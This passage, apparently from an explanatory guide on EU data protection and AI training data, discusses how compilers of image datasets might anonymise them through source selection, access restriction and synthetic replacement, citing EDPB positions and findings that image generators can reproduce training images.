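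Starting from material that is unlikely to relate to a person works better. Suppose a compiler selects 10 million images of minerals, microscope slides and empty seabed, of which 100 show a person. A filter that misses one in ten of these would leave about ten. At one image per second, a team of ten could check the whole collection in about seven weeks and remove them. The compiler would also have to remove or check the captions, web addresses and metadata that could name photographers.

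A dataset drawn only from the part of the web that contains no pictures of people would be much smaller than CommonPool. It would also be useless for teaching a model what a street or a wedding looks like.

#### Restricting access

Access controls affect whose ability to identify people matters. If data are properly secured, the EDPB normally considers only authorised users to have access, so a company may be able to disregard neighbours who would recognise someone by their raincoat in a blurred photo. This could make borderline records anonymous for that company.

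Restricting access does not anonymise a resume with a name on it, because authorised users can still read the name. The EDPB states that technical, organisational and contractual limits on access are not enough by themselves to make data anonymous. A conclusion that data is anonymous can also change suddenly if it depends on secrecy. If a leak makes people identifiable, the organisation that suffered it has to work out whether it must report a personal data breach.

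#### Replacing real data with synthetic data

Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate real ones. A compiler could replace each photograph of a person with a computer-generated picture of somebody who doesn't exist, and each caption with an invented one. The EDPB recommends considering this both before and after scraping. If every record were synthetic, the collection would contain no original photographs in which a face had been missed.

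Replacing only the records a filter flags would not make the dataset anonymous, because it would still contain the real records the filter missed. Replacing a person's face with a synthetic one doesn't help either if their real name remains.

Even a fully synthetic dataset can contain personal data. The EDPB warns that people may be able to draw specific and meaningful inferences about individuals from synthetic data, as they can from AI models. An image generator is trained on real pictures and may reproduce some of them. Hong and colleagues cite experiments in which the generators Stable Diffusion and Imagen produced almost identical copies of training images when given the original captions. Anyone compiling such a dataset would therefore have to check the synthetic pictures against the real ones, and would still need a lawful basis for training the generator on the real ones.
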